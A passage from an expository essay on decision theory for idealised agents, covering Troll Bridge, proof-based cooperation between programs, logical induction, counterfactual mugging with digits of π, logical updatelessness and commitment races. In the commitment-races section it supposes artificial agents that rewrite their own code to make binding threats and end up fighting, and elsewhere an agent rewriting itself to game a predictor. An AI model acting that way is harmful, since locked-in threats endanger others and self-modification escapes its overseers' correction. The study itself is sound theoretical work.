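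But this remedy protects the agent only when it evaluates its own acts. Soares and Fallenstein imagine using the algorithm to advise a program that always returns Low, when High would lead to the best outcome, Medium to the second best and Low to the worst. PA proves that the program never returns Medium, and therefore that if it returns Medium, the best outcome follows. If the algorithm happens to check Medium before High, it recommends Medium. The remedy doesn't explain what it means for a program to do something that it doesn't do. Slepnev acknowledged this gap, writing that nobody could say exactly what separates a silly conditional from a serious one.

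A reader of his post suggested that a conditional might be silly if its shortest proof works by refuting its "if" clause. Another participant replied that tampering with the formal system to make some proofs longer than others could bring back the same problem. Sam Eisenstat's results led to a more general counterexample.

### Troll Bridge

Demski's *Troll Bridge* presents these results as a story. An agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll will blow it up if the agent crosses for a dumb reason. In the simplest version, the troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent, meaning that PA proves a contradiction. The agent can instead take a worse route through the stream.

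| | PA is consistent | PA is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent crosses | +10 | −10 |
| Agent does not cross | 0 | 0 |

Practically every mathematician believes that PA is consistent, so the bridge is safe. The agent looks for the highest utility that it can prove for each act and takes the better act, in a way that protects it from the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem. It can still reason as follows within PA:

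1. Suppose PA proves that crossing leads to −10.
2. Suppose that the agent crosses anyway.
3. By its code, the agent crosses only if it has found a proof that crossing leads to something better, such as +10.
4. PA then proves that crossing leads to both −10 and +10, and so that the agent doesn't cross. It can also prove that the agent does cross, by following the agent's program. PA is therefore inconsistent.
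5. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
6. So if PA proves that crossing leads to −10, then crossing does lead to −10.
7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing leads to −10.

PA also proves that not crossing leads to 0, so the agent stays off the bridge.

It isn't unreasonable for this agent to refuse to cross. If PA is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency. (This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which follows from Löb's theorem when P is a contradiction.) An agent that acts only on proofs therefore can't establish that the bridge is safe. Demski objects to the agent's reasoning, because it ought to be unsure what would happen if it crossed but is certain that the bridge would blow up, as though crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

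The error costs more when the agent can weigh risks. Suppose it assigns probabilities, gives probability zero to anything that its logic refutes, immediately takes any act whose probability is zero, and otherwise maximises expected utility. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because crossing had probability zero. If the agent thought there was a probability p of this, crossing would be worth

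10 × (1 − p) − 10 × p = 10 − 20p,

and it should cross whenever p is below one half. But suppose its logic proves that crossing leads to −10. Crossing then looks worse than staying, so the agent could cross only through the rule for acts of probability zero, and the troll would blow up the bridge. Löb's theorem again turns this into a proof that crossing leads to −10. The agent stays put however small it thinks p is, and it would do so even if the explosion cost only 0.000001.

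A learning agent may have the same problem. According to Demski, an agent that gradually assigns probabilities to mathematical claims could cross safely many times, collecting 10 each time, and then stop crossing once it found the proof. In this version, the troll also blows up the bridge when the agent crosses as a random experiment.

Demski compares Troll Bridge with the smoking lesion. Inconsistency corresponds to the lesion because it would both make the agent cross and cause the explosion. The agent avoids crossing because crossing would be a sign of inconsistency. Proof-based agents assume they take an act and then see what follows, much as an EDT agent does. This is awkward for anyone who hoped formal proof would supply the logical dependence that FDT needs, because FDT was supposed to recommend smoking.

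One commenter thought the agent's reasoning was sane. To cross, it would have to prove that crossing was a good idea, and therefore that its own logic was consistent, which only an inconsistent system can do. Demski accepted this description but not the conclusion. He compared the agent to a chess player who rejects a move without working out whether it is good, because the player assumes that only a madman would make it and that the madman would then play the rest of the game badly. The commenter's defence is reasonable for the agent that acts only on proofs, but much weaker for the agent that can weigh risks, which gives up 10 to avoid a tiny loss that it should consider very unlikely.

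Another reader, Stuart, pointed out that the argument depends on details of the agent's code, such as what it does by default. Demski replied that the troll can be adjusted to match the agent. In his view, agents need something like Nesov's rule to avoid the common spurious proofs, but the rule exposes them to this rarer one. He leaves open whether a full theory of counterpossibles would solve the problem or whether Troll Bridge is too hard.

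### Programs that cooperate by proof

Löb's theorem can also help agents. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studied programs that see each other's source code before they choose. The simplest cooperative program, called CliqueBot, cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. No opponent can exploit it, but *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) notes that adding a comment to one copy's code is enough to make such programs defect. Simulating the opponent doesn't work either, because two programs that simulate each other never finish.

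FairBot instead cooperates if PA proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. When it plays another FairBot, each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, so it might seem that neither could begin. Slepnev was the first to show that they cooperate. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates":

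1. If PA proves A, the second FairBot cooperates, so B is true.
2. If PA proves B, the first FairBot cooperates, so A is true.
3. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each, so if "A and B" is provable, it is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B". Both programs find the proofs they need and cooperate.

This works even if different people wrote the two programs in different languages. Mutual defection would also have been consistent with the programs' code, but Löb's theorem guarantees the proof that each program needs before it cooperates. By the same argument, a program that defects only if it can prove that its opponent will defect will defect against itself. Unlike the spurious proof about the $10, the FairBots' proof is about an action they actually take.

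FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, although FairBot could safely defect. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw. For example, someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out and infect her friends is formally in a Prisoner's Dilemma with the virus. The virus "cooperates" by not mutating into something worse, but she has no obligation to cooperate in return.

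PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. It needs the second test because a program that checks only whether its opponent cooperates with it can't distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot. If such a program provably cooperates with FairBot, FairBot provably cooperates with it, just as CooperateBot does.

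PrudentBot carries out the second test in a stronger system, PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and only someone who assumes that PA is consistent can prove that no such proof exists. With the payoffs used earlier, the three programs score as follows:

| | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
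|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

No program does best against every possible opponent, because someone can always write one that cooperates with everybody except that program.

Critch extended the result to programs that could actually run. His FairBot searches only for proofs up to length k that its opponent cooperates, and defects if it finds none. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which implies that two such programs cooperate if k is large enough, rather than using up their time and then defecting, as one might expect.

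Two FairBots also form what the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium, in which neither player could do better by submitting a different program. An opponent gets 2 by cooperating with FairBot and 1 by defecting, so FairBot is already a best reply to itself. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) also derives this equilibrium in an appendix, again assuming that the formal system is sound. As with cooperating copies, each player acts only for its own payoff, and cooperating doesn't change its goals.

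The result depends on each program having the other's true source code. Barasz and colleagues ask whether it implies that sufficiently intelligent agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and answer "In a word, no, not yet." They call it artificial to assume that agents can exchange code with perfect reliability and run the enormous computations that even the finite versions may need. They don't think the theorems apply straightforwardly to people, who can read each other only a little, or to governments or companies. In games with several good outcomes, programs like FairBot turn the problem into bargaining over which outcome to choose, which the theorems don't settle.

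Critch is more optimistic. In *Acausal normalcy* (2023) he argues that agents with no way to communicate could reach agreements by writing proofs about each other. This takes less computation than simulating each other and avoids the endless regress. He recommends using Payor's lemma, which is simpler than Löb's theorem. Let x be "everyone cooperates", and suppose that everyone cooperates if it is provable that a proof of x would make x true. By the lemma, x is then provable. The lemma's proof takes only six lines and doesn't need a self-referential statement.

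A reviewer of Critch's post was unconvinced because searching for proofs is intractable and nobody knows a natural way to extend these arguments far beyond FairBots in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The reviewer still expected some mathematical justification for cooperation between agents who reason alike, though not one based on proofs. In practice, an agent usually has to choose before it can prove what another program will do, and often before it can prove what it will do itself.

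## Probabilities for one's own computation

An agent that has to choose before it can finish its proofs needs probabilities for whatever it hasn't worked out. But the standard laws of probability don't allow uncertainty about the result of a known calculation, including the one that produces the agent's own decision.

### Certain of every truth

Suppose an engineer knows exactly which program a computer runs but doesn't know what it will output. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two possible reasons. The program's input may depend on a coin toss she didn't see. Or the program may work out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, and she hasn't had time to do the same. She can work out the digit by thinking, but she has to look at the coin to learn how it landed.

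Probability theory lets the engineer be uncertain about the coin but not about the digit. It requires that if A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B). In standard logic, every statement implies every mathematical truth. If the digit is even, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is even, so the engineer has to be as sure that the digit is even as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised this problem by 1950.

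The same law applies to the output of the agent's own program. If the agent knows its program and input, and will take one box, it must be certain that it will do so before it starts to deliberate.

In some cases, an agent that knows every logical fact can't exist. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, describe a choice between a safe option that pays 1/2 and a risky one that pays 1 if the agent's program would choose the safe option in this problem, and 0 otherwise. If the agent knows it will choose the safe option, it should choose the risky one, which is worth more. If it knows it will choose the risky option, it should choose the safe one, because the risky one is worth nothing. So a deterministic agent can't both know its choice in advance and always choose the best option.

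In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai left this problem to an unspecified "mathematical intuition". He called logical uncertainty an open problem and wasn't committed to maximising expected utility under it. He described that part of the theory as "a temporary placeholder".

One could relax the law so that it applies only once the agent has proved that A implies B. The engineer could then be unsure about the digit, but the relaxed law wouldn't determine what probability she should give to the digit being even.

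### Prices that nobody can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues answer this question by treating probabilities as prices. They imagine that every sentence in a formal language has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner gives a sentence a probability of 30%, anyone may buy or sell its shares for 30 cents that day. Meanwhile, a slow process keeps proving theorems, which settles the value of more and more shares.

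A trader is a strategy for buying and selling these shares. It exploits the reasoner if its profits can grow without limit while its possible losses stay limited. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A logical inductor is a reasoner that no efficiently computable trader can exploit. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter paper on the same theory, states that a computable logical inductor exists whatever process supplies the theorems.

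Suppose a reasoner considers a new digit of π each day and always values a share that pays $1 if the digit is a 7 at 30 cents. A trader who sells it one share a day collects 30 cents each time and pays out $1 about one day in ten, making an average of 20 cents a day forever. A logical inductor can't keep making this mistake. If nobody can predict distant digits efficiently, its price has to approach 10 cents.

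The criterion also leads the reasoner to respect logical relations between claims it can't yet settle. Suppose it prices "this program returns 0" and "this program returns 1" at 60 cents each. A trader can sell one share of each for a total of $1.20 and pay out at most $1. If the reasoner kept making the same mistake about other programs, the trader's profits would grow without limit. A logical inductor therefore learns to make the prices of such claims add up to no more than $1, often before it can run the programs.

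Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's beliefs become fully consistent in the limit. The inductor also learns what its current beliefs are and comes to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones, while avoiding the usual paradoxes of self-reference. It can therefore be uncertain about its own program's output and improve its estimate as it computes.

These guarantees concern the long run. A trader that makes $1,000 from the reasoner's early mistakes and nothing afterwards hasn't exploited it, because its profits are limited. One could replace the prices for the first million days with arbitrary numbers, and the reasoner would still be a logical inductor. The criterion therefore doesn't guarantee that the reasoner's beliefs will be good on the day it has to make a particular decision. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but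 ultimately impractical". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory sets no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do, and gives no effective estimate of how much computation it will need for a given task.

### Bets on acts the agent never takes

Logical induction is a theory of belief, and Garrabrant and colleagues say it is not a method for making decisions. The obvious way to use it for decisions is to have the agent look up the expected utility of each act, given that it takes that act, and choose the act with the highest. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) shows that such an agent can keep choosing badly forever.

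He uses a version of the five-and-ten problem in which the agent faces the choice again every day. Taking the $5 is worth 0.5 and taking the $10 is worth 1. The agent takes the $5 only if the prices in its market imply that this is better. Suppose one trader starts with most of the market's money and bets that the agent will get 0.5 if it takes the $5, and about 0 if it takes the $10. Each bet is void if its condition doesn't come true. The other traders are too poor to move the prices much, so the agent takes the $5. The first bet is accurate and the second is void, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same the next day.

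The agent takes the $5 every day, yet its prices satisfy the criterion, because no other trader can make money from them. Its mistaken belief is only about what would happen if it took the $10, and no bet on that ever pays out. The spurious proof in the earlier version survived for a similar reason. Making the agent respect whatever it has already proved would repair this simple example, but logical induction was meant to handle cases where the agent can't prove what its acts lead to.

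Garrabrant considers having the agent take any act whose probability falls below some small threshold. This resembles Nesov's rule that an agent should take any act it can prove it won't take. Under the threshold rule, the agent sometimes takes the $10, the trader loses its bets, and the agent learns to take the $10 nearly every time. Trying bad acts may still be dangerous, even if the agent does it rarely. Garrabrant thinks the larger problem is that experiments can mislead the agent about deliberate acts, as in the security guard example.

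To show this, he gives the agent the money it takes plus a bonus of up to 100, which it gets in full only if its own prices imply that it is virtually certain to take the $5. An agent that reliably took the $5 could get close to 105. But the prices don't reveal whether the agent will experiment on a given day, so the bonus is the same whether it takes the $5 or the $10 in an experiment. Taking the $10 therefore always earns 5 more in the agent's experiments, so it learns to take the $10 and ends up with about 10. For the same reason, such an agent learns to defect against an opponent of similar power that is trying to imitate it. Its experimental defections don't correlate with what the opponent does, so it gets a better result by defecting.

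In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai lists unsolved problems. One is how to define logical conditionals and counterfactuals, and whether the definitions would lead to reasonable decisions. Another arises because his theory assumes the agent can read its own source code, which makes the correlation between its decision and someone else's a well-defined mathematical question. People can't read their own, and Dai asks how they should reason about such correlations.

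### Testing promises

Oesterheld and colleagues study agents that face a long series of decisions. They define a reward only for the option the agent actually takes, which avoids the question of what would have happened if it had acted differently. In each round, the agent chooses an option and estimates its reward, which lies between 0 and 1. The agent also considers a set of hypotheses, each of which gives a recommended option and a promised reward.

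A boundedly rational inductive agent has to meet two conditions:

1. In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it gets.
2. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent keeps testing it by following its advice. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if, over these tests, the total by which rewards fall short of promises grows without limit.

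These conditions solve the repeated five-and-ten problem. Suppose the agent always took the $5 and estimated a reward of 0.5. If a hypothesis recommended the $10 and predicted a reward of 1, its prediction would exceed the agent's estimate every day, so the agent would have to test it repeatedly. Every test would yield a reward of 1, so the agent couldn't keep rejecting the hypothesis. It would have to raise its estimate to 1, and it could then avoid overestimating only by taking the $10 almost every time.

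The same argument works for the choice between the safe and the risky option. Following a hypothesis that recommends the safe option and promises 1/2 always yields 1/2. The agent's estimate therefore has to be at least 1/2 in all but finitely many rounds. The agent can earn that much only by nearly always choosing the safe option, which it can do without working out what the risky option would have paid.

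Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent by auctioning each decision among the hypotheses. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its wealth. The winner chooses the agent's action, pays its bid and collects the reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much loses its money. Small allowances let it bid again. The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable except in trivial cases.

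Their agents learn to take one box in Newcomb's problem, as EDT recommends, if the million is there whenever they take one box. A predictor that knew only the agent's usual habits would cause the same trouble as Garrabrant's bonus, because it wouldn't foresee the agent's occasional tests of taking both boxes, and those tests would pay an extra $1,000.

When two such agents play each other, the theory allows many results. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a player can guarantee itself 1 by defecting. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any mixture of outcomes that gives both players more than 1 on average, there are two agents whose play settles arbitrarily close to it. The agents can learn to cooperate and get 2 each, even though each cares only about its reward in the current round. Cooperation lasts only if their tests of defection give low rewards, which happens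 if both tend to run them in the same rounds. But the agents could also settle on both cooperating in 60% of rounds and only the first defecting in the other 40%, which gives the first an average of 2.4 and the second 1.2.

The theory also gives little guidance on a decision that an agent faces only once. A rational agent eventually learns to treat an unpredictable binary digit of π as a fair coin, but it need not at first. And because the agent learns from the rewards it receives, it learns nothing about what it would have received if a coin had landed differently. It therefore has no reason to pay in counterfactual mugging, where the benefit of paying comes only if the coin lands the other way.

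### A digit instead of a coin

*Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, a 2009 forum post, replaces the coin in counterfactual mugging with a digit of π. A predictor announces that the 10,000th decimal digit is 8 and asks the agent for $100. If the digit had been odd, the predictor would have given the agent $10,000, provided that the agent would have paid for an even digit.

Before the agent calculates the digit, it should think that odd and even are equally likely. A policy of paying is then worth

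1/2 × $10,000 − 1/2 × $100 = $4,950.

Once the agent knows that the digit is even, paying only loses it $100. The sums are the same as with a coin, but the coin could have landed the other way, whereas there is no possible world in which the 10,000th digit of π is odd. The post uses the case to challenge the intuition that this difference matters.

The predictor's procedure is harder to describe. Suppose the digit is the 10,001st, which is 5, an odd number. The predictor has to work out whether the agent would have paid if the digit had been even, but running the agent's program won't show this, because the program will find that the digit is odd. In the post, the predictor edits the program instead. It finds the step that works out whether the digit is odd, replaces the result with the opposite answer, and runs the rest.

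A commenter asked whether the agent should also pay if the predictor used the number 0 instead of a digit of π, and how anyone could work out what would happen if 0 were odd. The commenter concluded that the answer depends on the details of the predictor's program. If the agent knew these details and the reward was high enough, it would rewrite itself to get the answer it wanted. The reply was that an agent's knowledge of a distant digit comes from one part of its program, whereas its knowledge that 1 is odd affects almost everything it does. This makes its knowledge of the digit easier to edit, but the post concedes that the calculation may not appear as a separate step in the program.

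The predictor could instead ask what the agent would do if someone told it that the digit was even. This question has a definite answer, because the predictor can run the agent's program with that message as input. But an agent that checked the claim would find it false. Another proposal is for the predictor to compare two proofs that assume the digit is even, one showing that the agent pays and the other that it refuses. If the first is much shorter, the predictor should conclude that the agent would pay. One objection is that if it is easy to prove what the digit is, the agent may have no way to make the proof that it pays shorter, and it seems odd to penalise it for that.

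If the predictor edits the program, the agent may have a simpler reason to pay. When its calculation returns "even", the agent can't tell whether the digit is even or whether the agent itself is the edited copy. If it is the copy, paying could earn the $10,000. The argument resembles the reply that an agent facing the Bomb might be the predictor's simulation. It lets the agent pay without treating an impossible world as possible, but only if the predictor works this way.

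### How much to know before choosing

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* argues for paying by asking what kind of successor an agent would build. Suppose the agent can't calculate the millionth digit of π but has to write a program that can. The program will face the mugging, and the agent will keep its winnings or bear its losses. The only choice that matters is whether the program should pay. Making it pay is the same as accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even, so an agent that would take this bet should write a program that pays. But once the program has calculated that the digit is even, being asked to pay looks to it like being asked to pay because 2 + 2 = 4.

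The agent can't avoid this by refusing to calculate. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* suggests that an agent following a good theory would pay in the mugging but still calculate the digit if someone offered an ordinary bet on it. Suppose the agent can bet $100 at even odds on whether the digit is odd or even. The table shows the value of three approaches to an agent that doesn't yet know the digit.

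| | Mugging | Ordinary bet |
|---|---|---|
| Never calculate the digit | $4,950 | $0 |
| Calculate it, then do what looks best | $0 | $100 |
| Choose a policy first, then calculate | $4,950 | $100 |

The third approach is logical updatelessness, in which the agent treats the result of its calculation as UDT treats an observation. It chooses in advance what to do after each possible result, using the probabilities it had before it calculated. In the mugging, it pays regardless of the result, and in the ordinary bet, it backs the result it calculated.

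The agent has been learning mathematical facts all along, so it then needs to decide which state of knowledge to take its probabilities from. If it assigns probability p to the digit being odd, paying is worth 10,000p − 100(1 − p), which is positive when p is above 1/101, or about 1%. The agent should therefore pay if it chooses from any state of knowledge in which p is above that threshold.

If the agent chooses from too late a state, it already knows that the digit is even and refuses. The predictor can foresee this, so the agent also gets nothing when the digit is odd.

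An agent that chooses from an early state may instead accept worthless offers. Suppose it uses the probabilities it had before it learned to add. A stranger could ask it for $100 and explain that he would have paid it $10,000 if 2 + 2 had equaled 5. By those probabilities, paying may be an excellent policy, and the agent could go on accepting such offers for other simple sums. After a thousand of them, it would have lost $100,000. The agent also needs to know some mathematics to see whether the predictor's program depends on its policy at all, so if it has thought too little, it may miss real opportunities too.

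Logical induction isn't a good starting point either. Its guarantees apply in the long run, but logical updatelessness needs the beliefs the agent had before it did the reasoning, and a logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything. Under physical uncertainty, an updateless agent can return to its prior, but Garrabrant points out that a logical inductor has no such prior.

Garrabrant illustrates what the agent loses with a bit that the agent knows but a more powerful predictor doesn't. The bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the agent again takes either 5 or 10. If the bit is 1, the agent also gets a bonus of up to 100, depending on how confident the predictor is that it would have taken 5 had the bit been 0. An agent that takes 10 when the bit is 1 and 5 when the bit is 0 can average close to (110 + 5)/2 = 57.5. The agent that learns from experience sees only that 10 is more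 than 5, so it always takes 10 and gets no bonus. He compares this to keeping a secret, since someone who has no secret may still want to behave as if she had one, because this protects her when she does.

A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* thought that the agent probably shouldn't pay in this case, though they didn't know how it should balance its earlier and later views. They noted that an ordinary observation tells a UDT agent where it is within a fixed collection of possible worlds, while a calculation can show that some of those worlds were never possible, which changes the collection the agent uses to compare policies.

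The argument about the successor doesn't fully answer this, because an agent that already knew the digit would build a successor that refuses. The post suggests that the designer would have to give the agent a fixed "logical prior", which would express how much the designer cares about each impossible world. Two agents that ranked every possible outcome the same way could still behave differently if they had different logical priors.

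A state in between, where the agent knows elementary arithmetic but not the digit, works for a single problem described in advance, but no one state suits every problem. A predictor might use the tenth digit of π or the trillionth, and if the agent waits to see which before it picks a state, it may already have worked out too much. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions*, a 2017 post, says that "we have no satisfactory account of logical updatelessness". Dai's 2023 list still includes the problem.

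### Racing to commit

Deciding how long to think becomes harder when other agents respond to the decision. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes this difficulty for agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their acts. Such agents will make a threat if the victim is likely to give in, and will give in to a credible threat if resisting would be worse. An agent can therefore gain by committing itself before the other does.

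His simplest example is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If one throws her steering wheel out of the window where the other can see it, the other has to swerve. We can use these payoffs for the first driver:

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| First driver swerves | 2 | 1 |
| First driver goes straight | 3 | 0 |

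Suppose each driver must decide whether to throw out the wheel before seeing what the other has done. A driver who waits will swerve. If q is the probability that the second driver commits, committing is worth 3(1 − q) to the first and waiting is worth 2(1 − q) + q = 2 − q. Committing is better when q is below one half. If both commit half the time, they average 1.5 each and crash in one game out of four, whereas they would get 2 each if both always waited.

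In Kokotajlo's problem, committing "first" can mean committing before working out what the other agent will do, rather than committing earlier in time. The agent that does this is in the stronger position, even if the two agents only reason about each other and never meet. This is why the person who demanded $9 out of $10 did better than the superintelligence that predicted the demand.

An agent that becomes updateless makes many commitments at once, so it has an incentive to do this early, when its beliefs are still poor, even though it would benefit from learning more first. Kokotajlo worries that the pressure to influence others will make agents commit much sooner than would be best for all of them. He imagines two artificial agents that each decide, after a little thought about game theory, to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as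 bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both are standard rules for dividing the gains from an agreement, but they can recommend different shares. When the agents meet years later, both are committed to fighting.

One objection is that people rarely carry out devastating threats. Kokotajlo answers that people find it hard to bind themselves, but a program could do so by changing its code, and others could verify the change. He once resolved to be updateless, and is now glad that he couldn't commit to anything.

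Sufficiently intelligent agents might also see the danger and look for an arrangement both would accept, perhaps by proof, as two FairBots do. This could work if each was confident enough that the other would take part. But to find such an arrangement, an agent has to think about what the other will do, and in a commitment race this can seem to lose it bargaining power.

In April 2025, a post called *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) could easily resist this kind of influence by making its own commitment before simulating the other agent. Within days, its author reported "a potentially fatal flaw" in the argument, but still thought the proposed solution might prevent disaster in a narrower case, where both sides race to commit and their demands turn out to overlap slightly.

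## The direct argument from timeless decisions to universal values

Timeless decision theory (TDT) treats a decision as the output of an abstract computation, which has no date or location. Many people who believe in moral truths think of them in the same way. A commenter in an online discussion of the theory connected the two ideas and called TDT an incomplete theory that might be halfway to a proof of universal values. We can set out the reasoning in four steps:

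1. TDT assumes a platonic reality outside time, and decisions belong to it.
2. Whatever belongs to that reality is universal by definition.
3. If one takes the theory further, the distinction between preferring and deciding starts to blur, so preferences may belong there too.
4. If anything there resembles a set of preferences over all minds, there are universal values.

The conclusion is conditional. The commenter hoped that such preferences would be found, but didn't say what they were or how to look for them.

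The commenter also objected to the name "timeless decision theory", because nobody would call mechanics "timeless thermodynamics". Thermodynamics describes heat and pressure, which result from the motions of huge numbers of particles, and mechanics describes those motions. By analogy, decision theory would be a rough theory for agents with limited information and would rest on something more basic.

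We can test this analogy by removing the uncertainty from the formula for expected utility. If the agent is certain that act a leads to outcome o, the sum Σ P(o if a) × U(o) reduces to U(o). The probabilities disappear, but the utility function remains and still belongs to a particular agent. Even an agent that knew everything would need a utility function in order to choose.

Another participant replied that the theory's own examples count against the argument. The smoking lesion assumes that the agent wants to smoke. A related case, the murder lesion, assumes that the agent wants to kill a rival, and the lesion makes people more likely both to shoot and to miss. Most readers don't approve of either activity, so the right choice in these cases depends on a utility function they don't share.

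The reply is correct about the examples, but it doesn't refute the argument, because someone could answer that philosophers choose simple desires to keep their examples short, and that a wiser agent would lose the desire to shoot anyone. We have to look at the steps separately to see whether TDT supports this answer.

### What "platonic" has to mean

The weakest meaning of "platonic" is that one computation can run in many places. TDT needs this, since Andy and his copy carry out the same computation. But Yudkowsky warns against reading the diagram as though the product of 678 and 987 itself changed the displays of the two calculators. He writes that there isn't "a little Platonic calculation floating out in space".

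He makes a similar point about an ordinary causal graph, in which the season affects the rain and the use of a sprinkler, and these affect whether the pavement is wet. No arrow leads into the node for the season, although seasons result from the tilt of the Earth and its orbit around the Sun. The graph leaves these causes out because they affect the pavement only through the season. Calculators and abstract outputs aren't fundamental objects in physics, but a graph with a node for either can still give good predictions.

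A stronger meaning is that mathematical objects exist independently of minds and matter. Philosophers disagree about this, and Hartry Field tried in 1980 to show that physics doesn't need such objects. Suppose he was right, and there are no numbers. The two calculators would still show the same digits, and anyone who bet on them differing would still lose. Andy and his copy would still choose the same number of boxes. Someone who doesn't believe in numbers therefore has the same reasons as anyone else to follow TDT.

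The strongest meaning comes from the physicist Max Tegmark, who holds that every structure that exists mathematically also exists physically. He calls the collection of these structures the Level IV multiverse. Wei Dai started from this view when he developed updateless decision theory (UDT). He asked what consequences a choice could have, other than logical ones, if all mathematical structures exist. Yudkowsky reached much the same idea without Tegmark's view, by way of Newcomb's problem and the design of artificial agents that can rewrite themselves, so the idea doesn't seem to depend on that view.

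The word "timeless" caused a similar misunderstanding. One reader worried that TDT relied on a theory of physics in which time is an illusion, and suggested that someone restate it without this assumption. Another answered that the theory includes no claim about whether time is real. It implies only that a decision shouldn't depend on when the agent considers it, which someone who thinks time really passes can accept.

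The argument is therefore wrong about what TDT assumes. But an advocate of universal values may have other reasons to believe in a platonic reality, so we should still ask what would follow if there were one.

### True for every observer, binding on every agent

Mathematical facts are universal in the sense that they are true for everyone. If a human and an alien disagree about 678 × 987, at least one of them has made a mistake. For values to be universal, every sufficiently rational agent would also have to hold them or act on them, whatever it wanted at the start.

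Suppose n(o) is the number of paperclips in outcome o. One agent has the utility function U(o) = n(o) and wants as many paperclips as possible. Another has V(o) = −n(o) and wants as few as possible. Both functions assign numbers to outcomes and are equally abstract, so if U exists outside time, V does too.

Both agents can follow TDT. Suppose they face Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, and each dollar pays for making or destroying 100 paperclips. Taking one box is worth $990,000 on average, which lets the first agent make 99 million paperclips and the second destroy the same number. Taking both boxes is worth $11,000 on average, or 1.1 million paperclips. Both agents therefore take one box, even though their goals are opposed.

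The two agents can agree on every fact, and each can work out that U favours building the factory and V favours melting the paperclips. If every preference on the platonic level were binding on every agent, each would have to maximise and minimise paperclips at the same time. Being abstract therefore can't be enough to make a preference binding.

TDT tells an agent to choose for every instance of its computation, but not for every rational agent. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the theory, an agent's computation includes its utility function, so the paperclip maximiser chooses for other maximisers and not for the minimiser. TDT's instruction therefore covers fewer agents than Immanuel Kant's rule that people should act only on principles that they could will everyone to follow, though the two may sound alike.

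A participant in another discussion used push-ups to show the difference between accepting a claim and being moved by it. If someone does 13 push-ups, she has done a prime number. Nobody disputes this, but hardly anyone would do push-ups because of it. By contrast, telling people that they could kill someone if they drive drunk usually affects what they do, because most people don't want to kill anyone. An agent that didn't care about killing could believe the warning and ignore it.

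Moral realists may think that this misses the point. Many of them claim that people have certain obligations regardless of what they want, but not that everyone will feel moved to fulfil them. On this view, the paperclip minimiser might have an obligation to make paperclips even though nothing could persuade it to. This position is coherent, but it isn't enough for universal values in the sense used here, because a perfectly rational minimiser might never act on the obligation.

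The philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane doubts that moral facts could close this gap. *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (Clarke-Doane, 2026) responds to Timothy Williamson, who holds that people know many moral truths and that these truths don't depend on anyone's mind. Clarke-Doane argues that even if Williamson is right, knowing the facts about what one ought to do doesn't settle what to do. The minimiser could learn that there ought to be more paperclips, just as it could learn that 13 is prime, and would still have to decide whether to make any.

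A realist could answer that it is irrational for an agent to know what it ought to do and not do it. That would make moral facts binding on every rational agent, but it requires a richer idea of rationality than TDT provides. By the standards of TDT, an agent that picks the best act according to V has made no mistake.

Yudkowsky himself rejects the idea that some argument could persuade every possible mind. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, he traces this idea to imagining a reasonable ghost inside the machine that could look over the program, decide it was wrong, and override it. But no such ghost exists because, as he puts it, "the code is the AI."

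Yudkowsky also tries to show how unlikely such an argument is by counting minds. A trillion bits can describe about 2^1,000,000,000,000 different minds, so a claim about all of them has that many chances to be false. One reader objected that some claims are true of every member of a huge collection. For example, every DNA sequence contains hydrogen. The reader added that Yudkowsky's principle is itself a claim about all minds, so it would count against itself.

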